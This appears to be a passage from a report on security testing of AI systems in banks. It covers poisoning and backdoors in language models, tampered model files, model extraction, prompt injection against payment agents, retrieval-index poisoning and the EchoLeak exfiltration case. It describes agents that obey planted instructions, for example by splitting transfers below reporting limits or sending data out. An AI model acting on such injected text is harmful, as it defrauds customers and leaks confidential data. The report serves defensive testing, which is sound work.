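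*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that evasion is a more critical risk than poisoning, and that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough transactions to affect training, given the huge volume a production system processes every day. This is a good argument about the model as a whole, but it is weaker against the attack Paladini and colleagues describe, which only needs to change how the model treats a few victims. Their result comes from a simulation, though, and an attack that depends on several rounds of retraining would be hard to fit into a twelve-week test. Evasion therefore seems the better choice for most tests of a fraud score.

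The enormous volume of text that language models learn from was also the usual reason not to worry about poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that volume protects them. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated each setup three times, for 72 models in all.

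The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

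The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The team got a similar result when it fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public interface.

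Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. They tested only simple behaviours, and in one experiment further clean training weakened the backdoor. Their work therefore does not show that 250 web pages can make a bank's assistant misdirect payments.

The fine-tuning result matters more to a bank because the bank may do the fine-tuning itself. If it fine-tunes the enquiries model on closed cases, a customer can write the email in a training example, but staff write the reply that the model learns to imitate. The simulated attacker in the fine-tuning experiment controlled both. A contractor who prepares the examples would come closer to that position than a customer would. A host-level test might find that the contractor's account can edit the training folder. A malicious edit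 would harm the handling of payment enquiries weeks later, but the finding will probably look like a minor permissions problem unless somebody retrains the model and looks for the trigger.

### Tampered model files

Many developers download trained models. Some of these models are saved in pickle, a Python file format that can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. An attacker can publish a model under a name that resembles a popular one, or replace a file in the bank's internal store. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, that steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine.

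*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9 per cent contained a pickle model in March 2025. Safer formats exist, including SafeTensors, which stores only the weights. A restricted loader for pickle files failed to load at least one model in 15.4 per cent of the repositories the team sampled, so some software libraries switch it off. The team also built two malicious models that got past current scanners.

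A host-level test can work well here because a malicious file, once it runs, starts processes and opens connections like any other malware, and testers and defenders know how to look for these. The attacker then has whatever access the server has. If the server hosts the fraud model, that might include payment records and the ability to switch off the screening.

Altered weights are harder to notice. A safe format prevents the file from running hidden instructions, but does not guarantee that the weights are the ones the developer produced. An attacker who can write to the bank's model store could replace the fraud model with one that approves payments to a particular merchant, and the file would still load normally. The bank could detect the replacement by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with that of the original, provided that it recorded the original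 checksum earlier and the attacker cannot change that record too.

### Copying a model through its answers

Extraction means sending a model many inputs, recording its answers and training a copy to reproduce them. The copy may be valuable in itself, but a fraudster would mainly use it to rehearse evading the original. Most of the strong evasion results above assume an attacker who can examine the model closely, and examining a good copy comes close to that without touching the bank's systems.

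In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used between 100 and 1,000 queries to copy models that classify records in tables. With 1,000 queries, a copy of one crop-classification model agreed with the original on 91.6 per cent of new records, while a copy of a model that recognises handwritten digits agreed on only 49.6 per cent. None of the six datasets came from a bank.

Some services return an explanation with each answer, which can show the ranges of values they used. Withholding those ranges did not stop the attack, because an attacker with a few similar records could estimate them. The attacker also had the advantage that the original model returned a probability for every possible answer and the copy used the same type of model. A shopper with a stolen card learns only whether the payment went through, so copying a fraud model from outside should be much harder. A lender that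 instantly quotes an interest rate may reveal more if the rate moves with the credit score. An employee or business partner who can see the scores would be in the best position to copy the model.

An extraction attack that spreads a thousand queries over twelve weeks sends about twelve a day. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes extraction from language models as a traffic-monitoring problem, since each query looks plausible and suspicion builds only over many of them. A host-level test would show a permitted user making permitted requests. The blue team can catch the attack only if somebody keeps the queries and examines them together.

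Language models are too large to copy in full this way, but *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts work from 2024 that used queries to recover part of the weights of production language models. Queries can also leak information about the training data. Magara and colleagues note that a copy can reduce the number of queries needed to work out whether a person's record was in the training set, although they did not test this. For a credit model, revealing that information would breach confidentiality in lending. A stolen copy of a fraud model would mainly harm payments, by making it possible to evade the original model.

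### Which facts identify a model

If a scope document lists only "language model" or "fraud score", testers cannot tell which weights they will face. They need at least five facts, and the enquiries desk can serve as an example.

| Fact | Example | Why it matters to testers |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact release, not just the product family | An attack may work on one release and fail on the next |
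| Host | The bank's own server, or the provider's | It determines who could tamper with the file and whose consent a test needs |
| Fine-tuned variant | A general model trained further on the bank's closed cases | The bank's own examples become a route for poisoning |
| Routing rule | Short emails go to a smaller, cheaper model | The sender can influence which model reads the email |
| Fallback model | An older model takes over when the main one is busy | An attacker who can cause a backlog may get a weaker target |

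For a predictive model, the control team should add the date of the last retraining and the score at which the bank acts. If the bank raises the score at which it declines a card payment from 0.5 to 0.7, some fraudulent payments that it used to decline will go through, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

A bank may not know all of these facts about a hosted model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that secretly serve a different model from the one they advertise, and notes that a busy provider might also reroute requests to another variant to balance the load. Some substitutes are the same model with its weights stored less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. The model can also change without any deception, for instance if the bank's software requests a general product name that always points to the newest release.

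It is difficult for a customer to check from outside whether a provider has swapped the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a statistical comparison with a trusted copy, which the customer can run if the model is openly available. A bank that uses a closed model has no such copy. Honest providers also run the same model in different ways, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an audit against one reference installation can mistake this variation for a swap. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model calls instead of the text it generates, because small changes in a prompt rarely alter the choice of tool. This method may suit agents, but it still needs a trusted reference.

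Suppose testers find in the third week of a test that a certain email makes the enquiries model label a complaint as a cancellation, and the provider changes the model version in the seventh week. When the testers and the blue team replay the attack months later, it fails, and the bank may conclude that it has fixed a weakness it never understood. The new version could also introduce a weakness after the testers have moved on. Newer models can be easier to attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that recent general-purpose models for tabular data were generally easier to evade than the best older ones.

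Fallbacks create a similar problem within a single day. Suppose a weaker model answers one request in ten at random, and an attack works only on that model. Testers who try the attack three times have a 73 per cent chance of failing every time. They would need 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. They need a log of which model answered each request to interpret a failed attack.

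### Training outside the bank's control

A bank could object that it cannot be expected to find weaknesses that come from a model's training, and that this is the provider's job. Other companies train large general-purpose models (foundation models) on data that the bank will never see. The bank cannot inspect that data or remove poisoned documents from it, and its testers may not add poisoned documents because that would harm the provider's other customers.

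The objection is right about one attack, poisoning a provider's original training data. This would make a poor objective for a bank's test because testers could not lawfully attempt it, and there is still little evidence that a backdoor planted this way would survive into the finished product. The objection is much weaker for other attacks. Many banks train fraud and credit models on their own customers' transactions. They also choose which model files to download and which examples to use in fine-tuning, and a test can cover all of these choices.

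A bank's lack of control over how a component was made does not normally keep that component out of scope. A bank cannot inspect how SWIFT develops its software, yet the ECB's sample scope includes SWIFT's systems. The bank does control how much depends on the component. Testers can examine this dependence without poisoning anything if the control team agrees to deliberately give a marked test case the wrong answer. For example, if the enquiries model labels that case "cancel payment", the testers can see whether a later check stops the cancellation before it reaches the payment system.

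## Agents and orchestration layers as separate targets

A wrong label from the enquiries model causes a financial loss only when the orchestration layer acts on it. An attacker who wants the €40,000 can therefore target the layer's inputs, connected tools or permissions without changing the model's weights.

### One enquiry from arrival to payment

The small firm's email about its missing €40,000 goes through seven steps if the bank decides to send the money again.

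| Step | What happens | What an attacker could influence | Authority exercised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input assembly | The orchestration layer joins the bank's instructions, the email, its attachments, the payment record and passages from the manual into one text | The email, the attachments and any free text in the payment record | Read access to customer records and the manual |
| Model call | The model reads this text and proposes a next step | The text, or the model itself | None, since the output is only text |
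| Choice of tool | The model names a tool, such as "send again", and fills in the account number and amount | The tool descriptions, and values the model copies from the email | None yet, but the choice settles which permission comes into play |
| Permission check | Software checks whether the service identity may do this | Usually nothing, unless the attacker has the token or can edit permissions | The bank's rules for that identity |
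| Human approval | A second employee accepts or rejects a repeated payment above €25,000 | The summary on the employee's screen, if the agent wrote it | The employee's own |
| Action | The payment system sends the money | Nothing further | The service identity's power to move money |
| Memory update | The layer stores a note about the case | The content of the note | Write access to what later cases will read |

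Most agents repeat this cycle several times for one enquiry. The result of each tool call becomes part of the next input, so every lookup can bring in more text written by an outsider. A conventional tester would concentrate on bypassing the permission check. An attacker who controls the input doesn't need to, because the service identity is already allowed to resend payments and the check correctly lets the request through.

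### Instructions hidden in the data

Prompt injection exploits the way the orchestration layer assembles the model's input. The bank's instructions and the customer's words reach the model as one run of text, and Zeng and colleagues' survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* identifies this shared channel as the root of the problem. A programmer who queries a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Language models have no equally reliable separation. Developers train them to give priority to the operator's instructions, and some models do this far better than others, but the model still has to infer from the text which sentences to follow.

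In direct injection, the attacker sends text to the agent, for instance by emailing the enquiries desk. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent will read while working for somebody else. An early paper on the indirect form, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), used a test application that could open the web page its user was viewing.

Suppose a fraudster sends the small firm an invoice that looks like its supplier's. White text on the white page says that this supplier's payments now go to a different account. The firm's bookkeeper sees an ordinary invoice and attaches it to the email to the bank about the missing €40,000. The agent extracts all the text, including the white text, and may then send the money to the fraudster. The fraudster never contacts the bank, which receives the invoice from a genuine customer.

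*AgentVigil* (2025) shows something similar outside banking. A product review posted from an ordinary customer account redirected a shopping agent that read it. The shop was a local copy made for the experiment, and the attack didn't involve breaking into any machine.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of an attacker who lacks it. The payment system receives a valid request from a known account, and the agent's activity looks normal in the logs. The blue team would have to compare the payment with the original enquiry to see that something is wrong.

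Filters that scan incoming text help only partly. Zeng and colleagues cite experiments in which instructions hidden inside emoji got past detectors every time on two datasets, while the language model could still read them. Injected text can also be ordinary, such as "our supplier has changed banks". Honest customers often write this, and a filter that blocked the sentence would block them too.

### How often such attacks succeed

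The same survey, by Zeng and colleagues, reports an average success rate of about 71.9 per cent for one automated attack on commercial agents. The figure comes from *AutoHijacker*, a 2025 paper on indirect injection by Xiaogeng Liu, Somesh Jha and others. In this attack, a language model writes the text to plant, observes how the target agent responds and keeps a memory of what worked, which it then uses on new tasks. The attack works without access to the internals of the target's model or tools. Building the memory takes many attempts, but each later attack takes little effort.

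The survey doesn't name the commercial agents or give their tasks, the number of attempts behind the average or the criteria for success. But it predicts that the attack will transfer directly to financial work such as processing new customers' identity documents. The method may well transfer, since it needs no inside knowledge, but the percentage is less likely to, because a bank's agent has its own tools and permissions and quite possibly a different model.

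*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test set for finance with 31 simulated settings, including loan approval and the review of cross-border remittances. Each has a database that the agent can change, so the researchers could check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. They defined 107 weaknesses, modelled on real regulatory violations, and attacked each with eight techniques, for 856 attacks in all. Some techniques forged system messages or hid commands in code, while others relied on role play, urgency or claims of seniority.

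Across ten models, the average attack success rate ranged from 6.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50 per cent for Qwen3-Max. Both figures are for agents without added defences, although the paper's abstract can give the impression that defences were in place. An attacker needs only one technique to work, and at least one worked against Haiku on 28 of the 107 weaknesses and against Qwen3-Max on 92. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher average than Haiku, 7.4 per cent, but at least one technique worked against it on only 22 weaknesses.

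In one successful attack, the attacker sent a message announcing a system test and asking the remittance agent to split a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten parts. The agent called its tool for splitting transfers, which launderers could use to stay below the amounts that banks must report. In a failed attack, an attacker posing as a colleague asked an agent to finish approving a loan of 1.5 million yuan for a customer who earned 15,000 a month. The agent refused because its instructions capped loans at fifteen times the borrower's monthly income.

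These results depend on the tools as much as on the models. The remittance agent's payment tool has a setting that overrides the sanctions check, so *FinVault* partly measures whether an attacker can persuade the model to use that setting. A bank whose payment system runs the sanctions check itself and offers no override doesn't have this weakness, whichever model it uses. A bank whose tools give the agent more freedom than *FinVault*'s do could do worse than the published figures.

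The test set has other limits for a control team. Its attackers write to the agent directly, so it doesn't measure attacks through planted invoices or web pages. The ten models tested were current in 2025. The results by business area are also hard to use. The paper's list puts the remittance scenario under securities and automated insurance claims under credit, so the payments column doesn't give a success rate for payment agents.

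Yang and colleagues also tried three ready-made detectors. LLaMA Guard 4 had the highest detection rate, flagging 61 per cent of the attacks, but it also flagged 30 per cent of the legitimate requests. At that rate, three in ten honest customers using the enquiries desk would wait for an employee to look at their case.

*FinHarness* (2026) runs 107 attack cases from *FinVault* on a single model, OpenAI's small and fairly old GPT-4o mini, and varies the safety software around it. This is closer to what a bank wants to know about its orchestration layer, but each case ran only once, on a model the bank may never have used.

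Low success rates also need some caution, especially if they come from an automated tool. *Learning to Inject*, by Chen, Zhang and Tramer, notes that the strongest methods still rely on human testers and handwritten text. A jailbreak, which is an attempt to get a model to drop its safety rules, only has to make the model generally compliant. An injection has to produce one particular tool call with the right values in it, and random attempts almost never do. The paper proposes a way to automate the search for injections that work. Until such methods are routine, a bank learns very little from scanning its agent for an afternoon and finding nothing.

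### Tool connectors and service identities

An agent reaches other systems through connectors, which present each operation as a tool with a name, a description and a list of values to fill in. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents find and call tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The model reads the descriptions to choose a tool, so whoever writes a description writes part of the model's input.

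Agents with many tools often retrieve a few likely candidates from a library before the model picks one. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, by Shi, Yuan and colleagues, shows how an attacker without access to the agent can steer this process by adding a malicious tool with a crafted description. If the enquiries desk already had a tool for checking invoices, an attacker could add a second one with a description written to make the agent choose it, and would then receive the invoices.

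The attacker needs to get a tool into the library, and could do so by buying or compromising a connector that the bank already uses. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) mentions tools that behave properly until the customer trusts them and then change. A bank that reviews a connector only once, before installing it, will miss the change.

How much harm a misled agent can do depends on the permissions of its service identity. Guda and colleagues, consultants who deployed agents to check new customers for a consumer credit product, found that the identity systems in use had no process for fitting an account's permissions to an agent's narrow task. By default, agents used production service accounts with far more permissions than any one task needed, and access reviews later found grants that no job role justified. This account covers a single deployment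 and comes from the people who built it. They attribute the problem to identity systems that assume an employee with a job description, which is unlikely to be unique to their deployment.

If the agent on the enquiries desk can look up every customer's payments, one customer's email can make it fetch another customer's records. The bank could instead issue a token for each case that covers only that customer's payments and expires when the case closes. The agent then couldn't fetch anyone else's records, even if the prompt injection in the email worked.

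### The Salesloft Drift theft

An attacker who has an agent's OAuth tokens, which let one program use another without a password, doesn't need to mislead the agent. In August 2025, attackers used such tokens against companies that used Drift, a website chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. These companies had connected Drift to other services, mainly Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records.

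Salesloft confirmed that intruders got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the use of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves ran ordinary queries to count and export records, including support cases and lists of users. They then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to cloud services such as Amazon's. They deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

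On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products but did not tell them about the theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 28 August Google added that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organisations the campaign might have affected (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

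This was a conventional theft of credentials from an AI product. Larsen and colleagues do not attribute it to a flaw in the core Salesforce platform, and they describe no manipulation of a model. A test that only tried to trick the chatbot in conversation would have missed this kind of attack. The email part of the case also shows the value of narrow permissions, since the tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

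Testers in a TLPT can't break into a supplier to get such a token without the supplier's consent, but the control team could give them one as a leg-up. The testers could then find out what the token gives access to, and whether the blue team notices the chat agent exporting the customer database.

### Memory and messages between agents

Memory lets an attack continue after the agent has processed the malicious email. Suppose the agent keeps notes on suppliers. In March, a fraudster's email leads it to note that a supplier has moved to a new account. In May, another customer asks in good faith about a missing payment to that supplier, and the agent mistakes the note for the bank's own information. A filter on incoming mail finds nothing in May because that email is harmless.

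A memory confined to one case would not have carried the note over. To judge the risk, a control team needs to know how long the agent's memory lasts, which cases share it and whether staff can see where a note came from.

Something similar can happen when several agents share the work. One might read the emails and another send the payments. The payment agent sees only the first agent's summary of an email, which comes from inside the bank. If the summary repeats the fraudster's instruction, the payment agent may give that instruction more weight than if it had read it in the original email.

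In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, a separate step reduced this risk by extracting only the required fields from each document, so the raw text never reached the model. They say that a crafted value inside a field can still get through. Software can easily check the format of an account number, but a valid format doesn't prove that the account belongs to the supplier. A free-text field such as "reason for enquiry" is harder to check.

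Chains of agents also make an attack harder to investigate. The deployment kept logs of tool calls, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace them to the cases they concerned. In a TLPT, the blue team at such a bank would struggle to report what it had detected or to replay the attack with the red team.

### What staff approve

The agent cannot give the second employee's approval, but the strength of that control depends on what the employee sees. If the agent writes the summary on the approval screen, an injection that changes the account number can also make the summary read "send again to the same account". An employee who doesn't open the payment record will miss the change.

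The bank can instead have the payment system generate the approval screen from the exact payment it is about to make and highlight any change of account. The bank also needs to tie the approval to that payment, or the agent could get approval for one account number and then submit a different one.

An agent might also avoid the approval step by splitting a payment. Two payments of €20,000 would each stay below the €25,000 per-payment limit, much like the split remittance in *FinVault*. A limit on the total for each case would catch this.

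*FinVault* counts an attack as successful without giving an employee the chance to stop it, so its figures may overstate the danger for a bank with careful approvers. A covert test can show whether approvers are careful, because people tend to check more thoroughly when they know about an exercise. Guda and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to have the authority to stop them. An enquiries agent may not count as high-risk, and even if it does, that authority helps only if the employee has some reason to suspect the payment.

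### What ordinary application testing covers

A bank's security staff might reply that none of this needs a new kind of target. Connectors are web services and tokens are credentials, and the yearly tests that DORA requires already cover both. An application tester will look for tokens left in source code, check that tokens expire and see whether a connector accepts requests it should refuse.

The reply is right about the Salesloft Drift theft. Nobody needed to understand language models to ask how Salesloft stored its tokens or what those tokens could open. The reply is also largely right about excessive permissions. Guda and colleagues report that access reviews found theirs, and such a review costs far less than a simulated attack. A bank that hasn't done this work should probably do it before its testers spend twelve weeks on injection.

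Testing the connector as an application does not test how the agent decides what to request. An application tester sends the connector a request from an account without permission and confirms that the connector refuses it. After a prompt injection, the agent sends a correctly formatted request for a plausible amount from an account that has permission. The connector, the token and the payment system would each pass a separate test, and the fraudster would still get the money. The weakness comes from combining an outsider's text, a model that acts on it and an identity authorised to make payments.

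Model validation may not catch it either. According to Guda and colleagues, US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

A bank could extend its application tests to send hostile emails through the whole chain, from the inbox to a test payment. The security staff's reply would then hold for most of the attacks described here. But the tests still wouldn't show whether defenders would notice a real attack, because the defenders would know that a test was running.

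## Retrieval pipelines as separate targets

A bank can restrict its enquiries agent's permissions, choose a model that resists prompt injection, and still resend a €40,000 payment without a second signature because the agent read a false page with the wrong approval limit. The page can work without a hidden instruction if it reaches the model looking like one of the bank's own rules. An attacker can arrange this at several points between the procedure manual and the model's input.

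### From the procedure manual to the model's input

The table follows a page of the manual through the pipeline. It assumes that a central platform team runs the index for several departments, though other banks divide the work differently.

| Stage | Usual owner | Who can write to it | How a compromise changes a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source repositories | The department that wrote the documents | Its editors, and customers if the pipeline collects their emails or uploads | A false limit enters as the bank's own rule |
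| Ingestion and parsing | Platform team | Its engineers, and the author of any file it reads | The parser picks up text that people cannot see, or skips the circular that lowered the limit |
| Division into passages | Platform team | Engineers who set the length of a passage | A rule loses its exception |
| Embedding (turning a passage into numbers) | Platform team, or the provider of the embedding model | Engineers and the provider | The search ranks the wrong passages first |
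| Vector index | Platform team | The ingestion software's service identity, and database administrators | An attacker adds or deletes a passage without touching the manual |
| Search and reranking | Platform team | Engineers who set how many passages go forward | The right passage falls below the cut-off |
| Access filtering | Platform team and document owners | Anyone who can change permissions or labels | Another customer's file reaches the case |
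| Insertion into the model's input | The agent's developers | The same developers | The model cannot tell a circular from a customer's email |

Most of these stages belong to people who can't judge the content. The platform team can open the index but has no reason to know that €250,000 is wrong, while the head of payments, who approves every change to the manual, may never have seen the index.

Splitting documents can do harm even without an attacker. Suppose one sentence in the manual requires a second approval for repeated payments above €25,000, and the next requires one for every payment to a new account. If the pipeline splits the page between these sentences, the agent may retrieve only the first.

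The index is also a copy, so it can keep supplying a page after the bank has withdrawn the original. Guda and colleagues found this in the system they deployed to check new customers. A superseded policy had stayed in the retrieval store, so the system kept demanding extra verification that customers no longer needed. An internal audit found the fault, rather than a security test. An attacker could get the same effect by stopping the software from deleting old pages, and anyone who checked the manual itself would find it correct.

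### How one added passage wins the search

Each list of numbers in the vector index is an embedding, or vector. Many pipelines compare a question with a passage using cosine similarity, which multiplies their two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

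Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose the orchestration layer shortens the small firm's email to the question "When does a repeated payment need a second approval?", and the embedding model turns the question into the vector (3, 4, 0). The index holds three passages, and an attacker then adds a fourth.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
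|---|---|---|
| The real rule, with the limit of €25,000 | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| How to trace a missing payment | (5, 0, 0) | 0.60 |
| Cut-off times for same-day payments | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 |
| Added: the question itself, then "above €250,000" | (3, 4, 1) | 0.98 |

For the real rule, the products add up to 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, the square root of 9 + 16, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For the added passage, the products add up to 25 and the lengths are 5 and about 5.10, so the similarity is 0.98.

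If the pipeline passes on just the best match, the model now receives only the €250,000 limit. If it passes on two passages, the model receives both limits and has to choose between them. To push the real rule out, the attacker needs as many passages that outscore it as the pipeline passes on. The score does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies this displacement in isolation in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved documents. The paper points out that a document resembling the question can push out legitimate evidence before any malicious instruction runs, so a filter that looks for instructions may find nothing to block.

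The attacker in the example knew what question the pipeline would be asked. Outsiders usually have to guess this, but a fraudster who writes to the enquiries desk doesn't, because the pipeline searches with the text of the fraudster's message.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker can add texts to a collection but cannot read it. In the harder version, the attacker also cannot use or inspect the search software or the answering model. Each planted text opens with the target question, so that the search finds it, and continues with about thirty words, written by GPT-4, that support a false answer. For the question of who runs OpenAI, one such text states that Tim Cook left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive.

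The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three public question sets, with collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and planted five texts for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions in the three sets. Results with seven other models were similar, with none below 88 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 90 per cent is a fair summary of these experiments.

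Both parts of the planted text mattered. On the first question set, text containing only the question was retrieved every time but produced the false answer in 3 per cent of cases. Text containing only the false claim produced it in 69 per cent.

The set-up favoured the attacker, though. The pipeline passed five texts to the model and the attacker planted five, so the model saw almost nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones retrieved, and proposes an alternative called CorruptRAG. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), CorruptRAG needs only one text, which presents the false answer as a correction with words such as "the latest data confirms". A bank's circulars are full of genuine corrections, so a page that claims to replace an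 earlier limit would not look odd.

The questions in *PoisonedRAG* also had short factual answers, similar to an approval limit or a cut-off time. Its success rates therefore give a bank little evidence of how easily planted texts would sway a judgement, such as whether a customer's story is plausible.

### Stronger pipelines and defences

Many pipelines use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question beside each candidate passage and sorts the candidates again. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing poisoning attacks did far worse once the pipeline cut documents into passages and reranked them. An attacker writes a whole document, but the search compares passages, and a cut can separate the words that attract the search from the false claim. The paper also presents an attack built to survive both steps, which consistently outperformed the older ones, so reranking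 makes poisoning harder but does not rule it out.

Hybrid search, which combines similarity with keyword matching, can help too. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes an attack that needs its planted documents to be retrieved together. This happened 38 per cent of the time with similarity search alone and never with three hybrid settings. Attacks tuned to the target collection ranked first or second in all three attempts, while attacks written for a different collection were not retrieved in any of three. Three attempts are weak evidence, but somebody who has read the bank's manual, such as an employee or a former contractor, could plausibly imitate it better.

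The same paper tested five language models against 15 attack scenarios. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios (46.7 per cent) on GPT-5.3, the most resistant model, 9 (60 per cent) on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 (93.3 per cent) on Llama 4. With so few scenarios, only the result for Llama 4 clearly differs from the other two.

Many published defences are filters that inspect retrieved passages before they reach the model. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defences. According to Kumar and Sahaym, it found that such filters had "negligible impact" on optimised attacks. Other papers report nearly perfect detection. Kumar and Sahaym attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers build their test attacks.

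PoisonedRAG's planted texts contain the exact target question, which genuine documents rarely do, so a filter can score well by spotting the question. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined, at least eight used planted texts containing the question, and five more used texts with some other giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. When they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's texts and changed nothing else, the search still found 93 per cent of them, but the share missed by a filter called RAGuard rose from 19 to 76 per cent.

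A bank also needs to know how many genuine passages a filter rejects, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report this for the setting proposed for deployment. When Kumar and Sahaym ran several defences on four collections, the share of genuine documents rejected ranged from 0.3 per cent to 42 per cent. A filter at the upper end would often discard the real approval limit even when no one is attacking. Their paper is a preprint, and they tested their own rebuild of RAGuard, so the original might do better. They also report that their own detector let through 97.7 per cent of the documents planted by an attacker who knew how it worked.

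Newer work has started to measure how often defences remove harmless documents by mistake. *GuardRAG* (2026), a defence tested on six models, counts these removals and fetches ten passages instead of the usual five before filtering. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), an attack adapted to such defences, spreads poisoned content across a varied set of passages and tests this against eight defences, including RAGuard.

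*Divide and Doubt* also counts how many planted passages the search returns before any defence acts. Testers at a bank could likewise record separately whether the search found a planted page, whether a filter removed it, whether the model relied on it and whether the payment changed. An attack that fails at the search doesn't test the bank's filter or model.

### What an index can reveal

An index built from several repositories can bring together documents that those repositories keep apart. The ingestion software has to read everything it indexes, so its service identity usually has wide access. Unless the software copies each document's permissions along with the text, the index has no record of who may read what.

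If the bank indexes closed cases so that the agent can see how clerks solved similar problems, the small firm's email about its missing payment may retrieve another firm's case, with that firm's account number and balance. The agent may then quote them in its reply. This can happen without an attack, but a fraudster who notices the mistake can write emails designed to retrieve particular cases.

To prevent this, the bank can filter passages by customer and case before they reach the model. Telling the model to keep other customers' details secret is a weaker control, because the model may still reveal anything in its input. Permissions also change, so if the index refreshes them once a week, an employee who leaves the fraud team on Monday might still be able to search the team's files until Sunday.

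An attacker can ask questions and judge from the answers whether a particular document is in the collection, even if the answers never quote it. This is called membership inference, and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, cites several papers on it. If the collection includes files on suspected money launderers, a customer could learn that a file exists, which the law generally forbids banks to tell them.

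The embeddings are sensitive too, because they are not encrypted and an attacker may be able to recover text from them. A team may still guard the vector index less carefully than the documents, because embeddings look like meaningless numbers. An attacker with access to the same embedding model can embed guesses at the text and see which comes closest to a stolen vector. With enough examples, the attacker can also train a second model to turn embeddings back into words. Short passages are generally easier to reconstruct than long ones, because the same number of values describes less text.

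In many pipelines a thief can skip this work, because the database stores each passage's text beside its embedding so that it can be inserted into the model's input. A stolen copy of the index then contains the documents as well. A conventional test can find an unprotected index or backup, but the testers will rate the finding too low if they assume it contains only harmless numbers.

### EchoLeak

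The best-documented case of an attack through retrieved content is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using company material from their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and chat history, according to Ravia (2025) in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Ravia heads the research team that found the flaw. The team was then called Aim Labs and is now part of Cato Networks.

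Someone who cannot use a company's Copilot can still get text into it by emailing an employee. Researchers sent such an email from outside the company. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents, treat the email's text as instructions, and send confidential data to an outside server. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers bypassed Microsoft's prompt injection filter and the controls meant to stop Copilot's answers from contacting outside servers.

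Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Access filtering would not have stopped it, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the documents. Anything in Copilot's input could have leaked, including earlier parts of the conversation.

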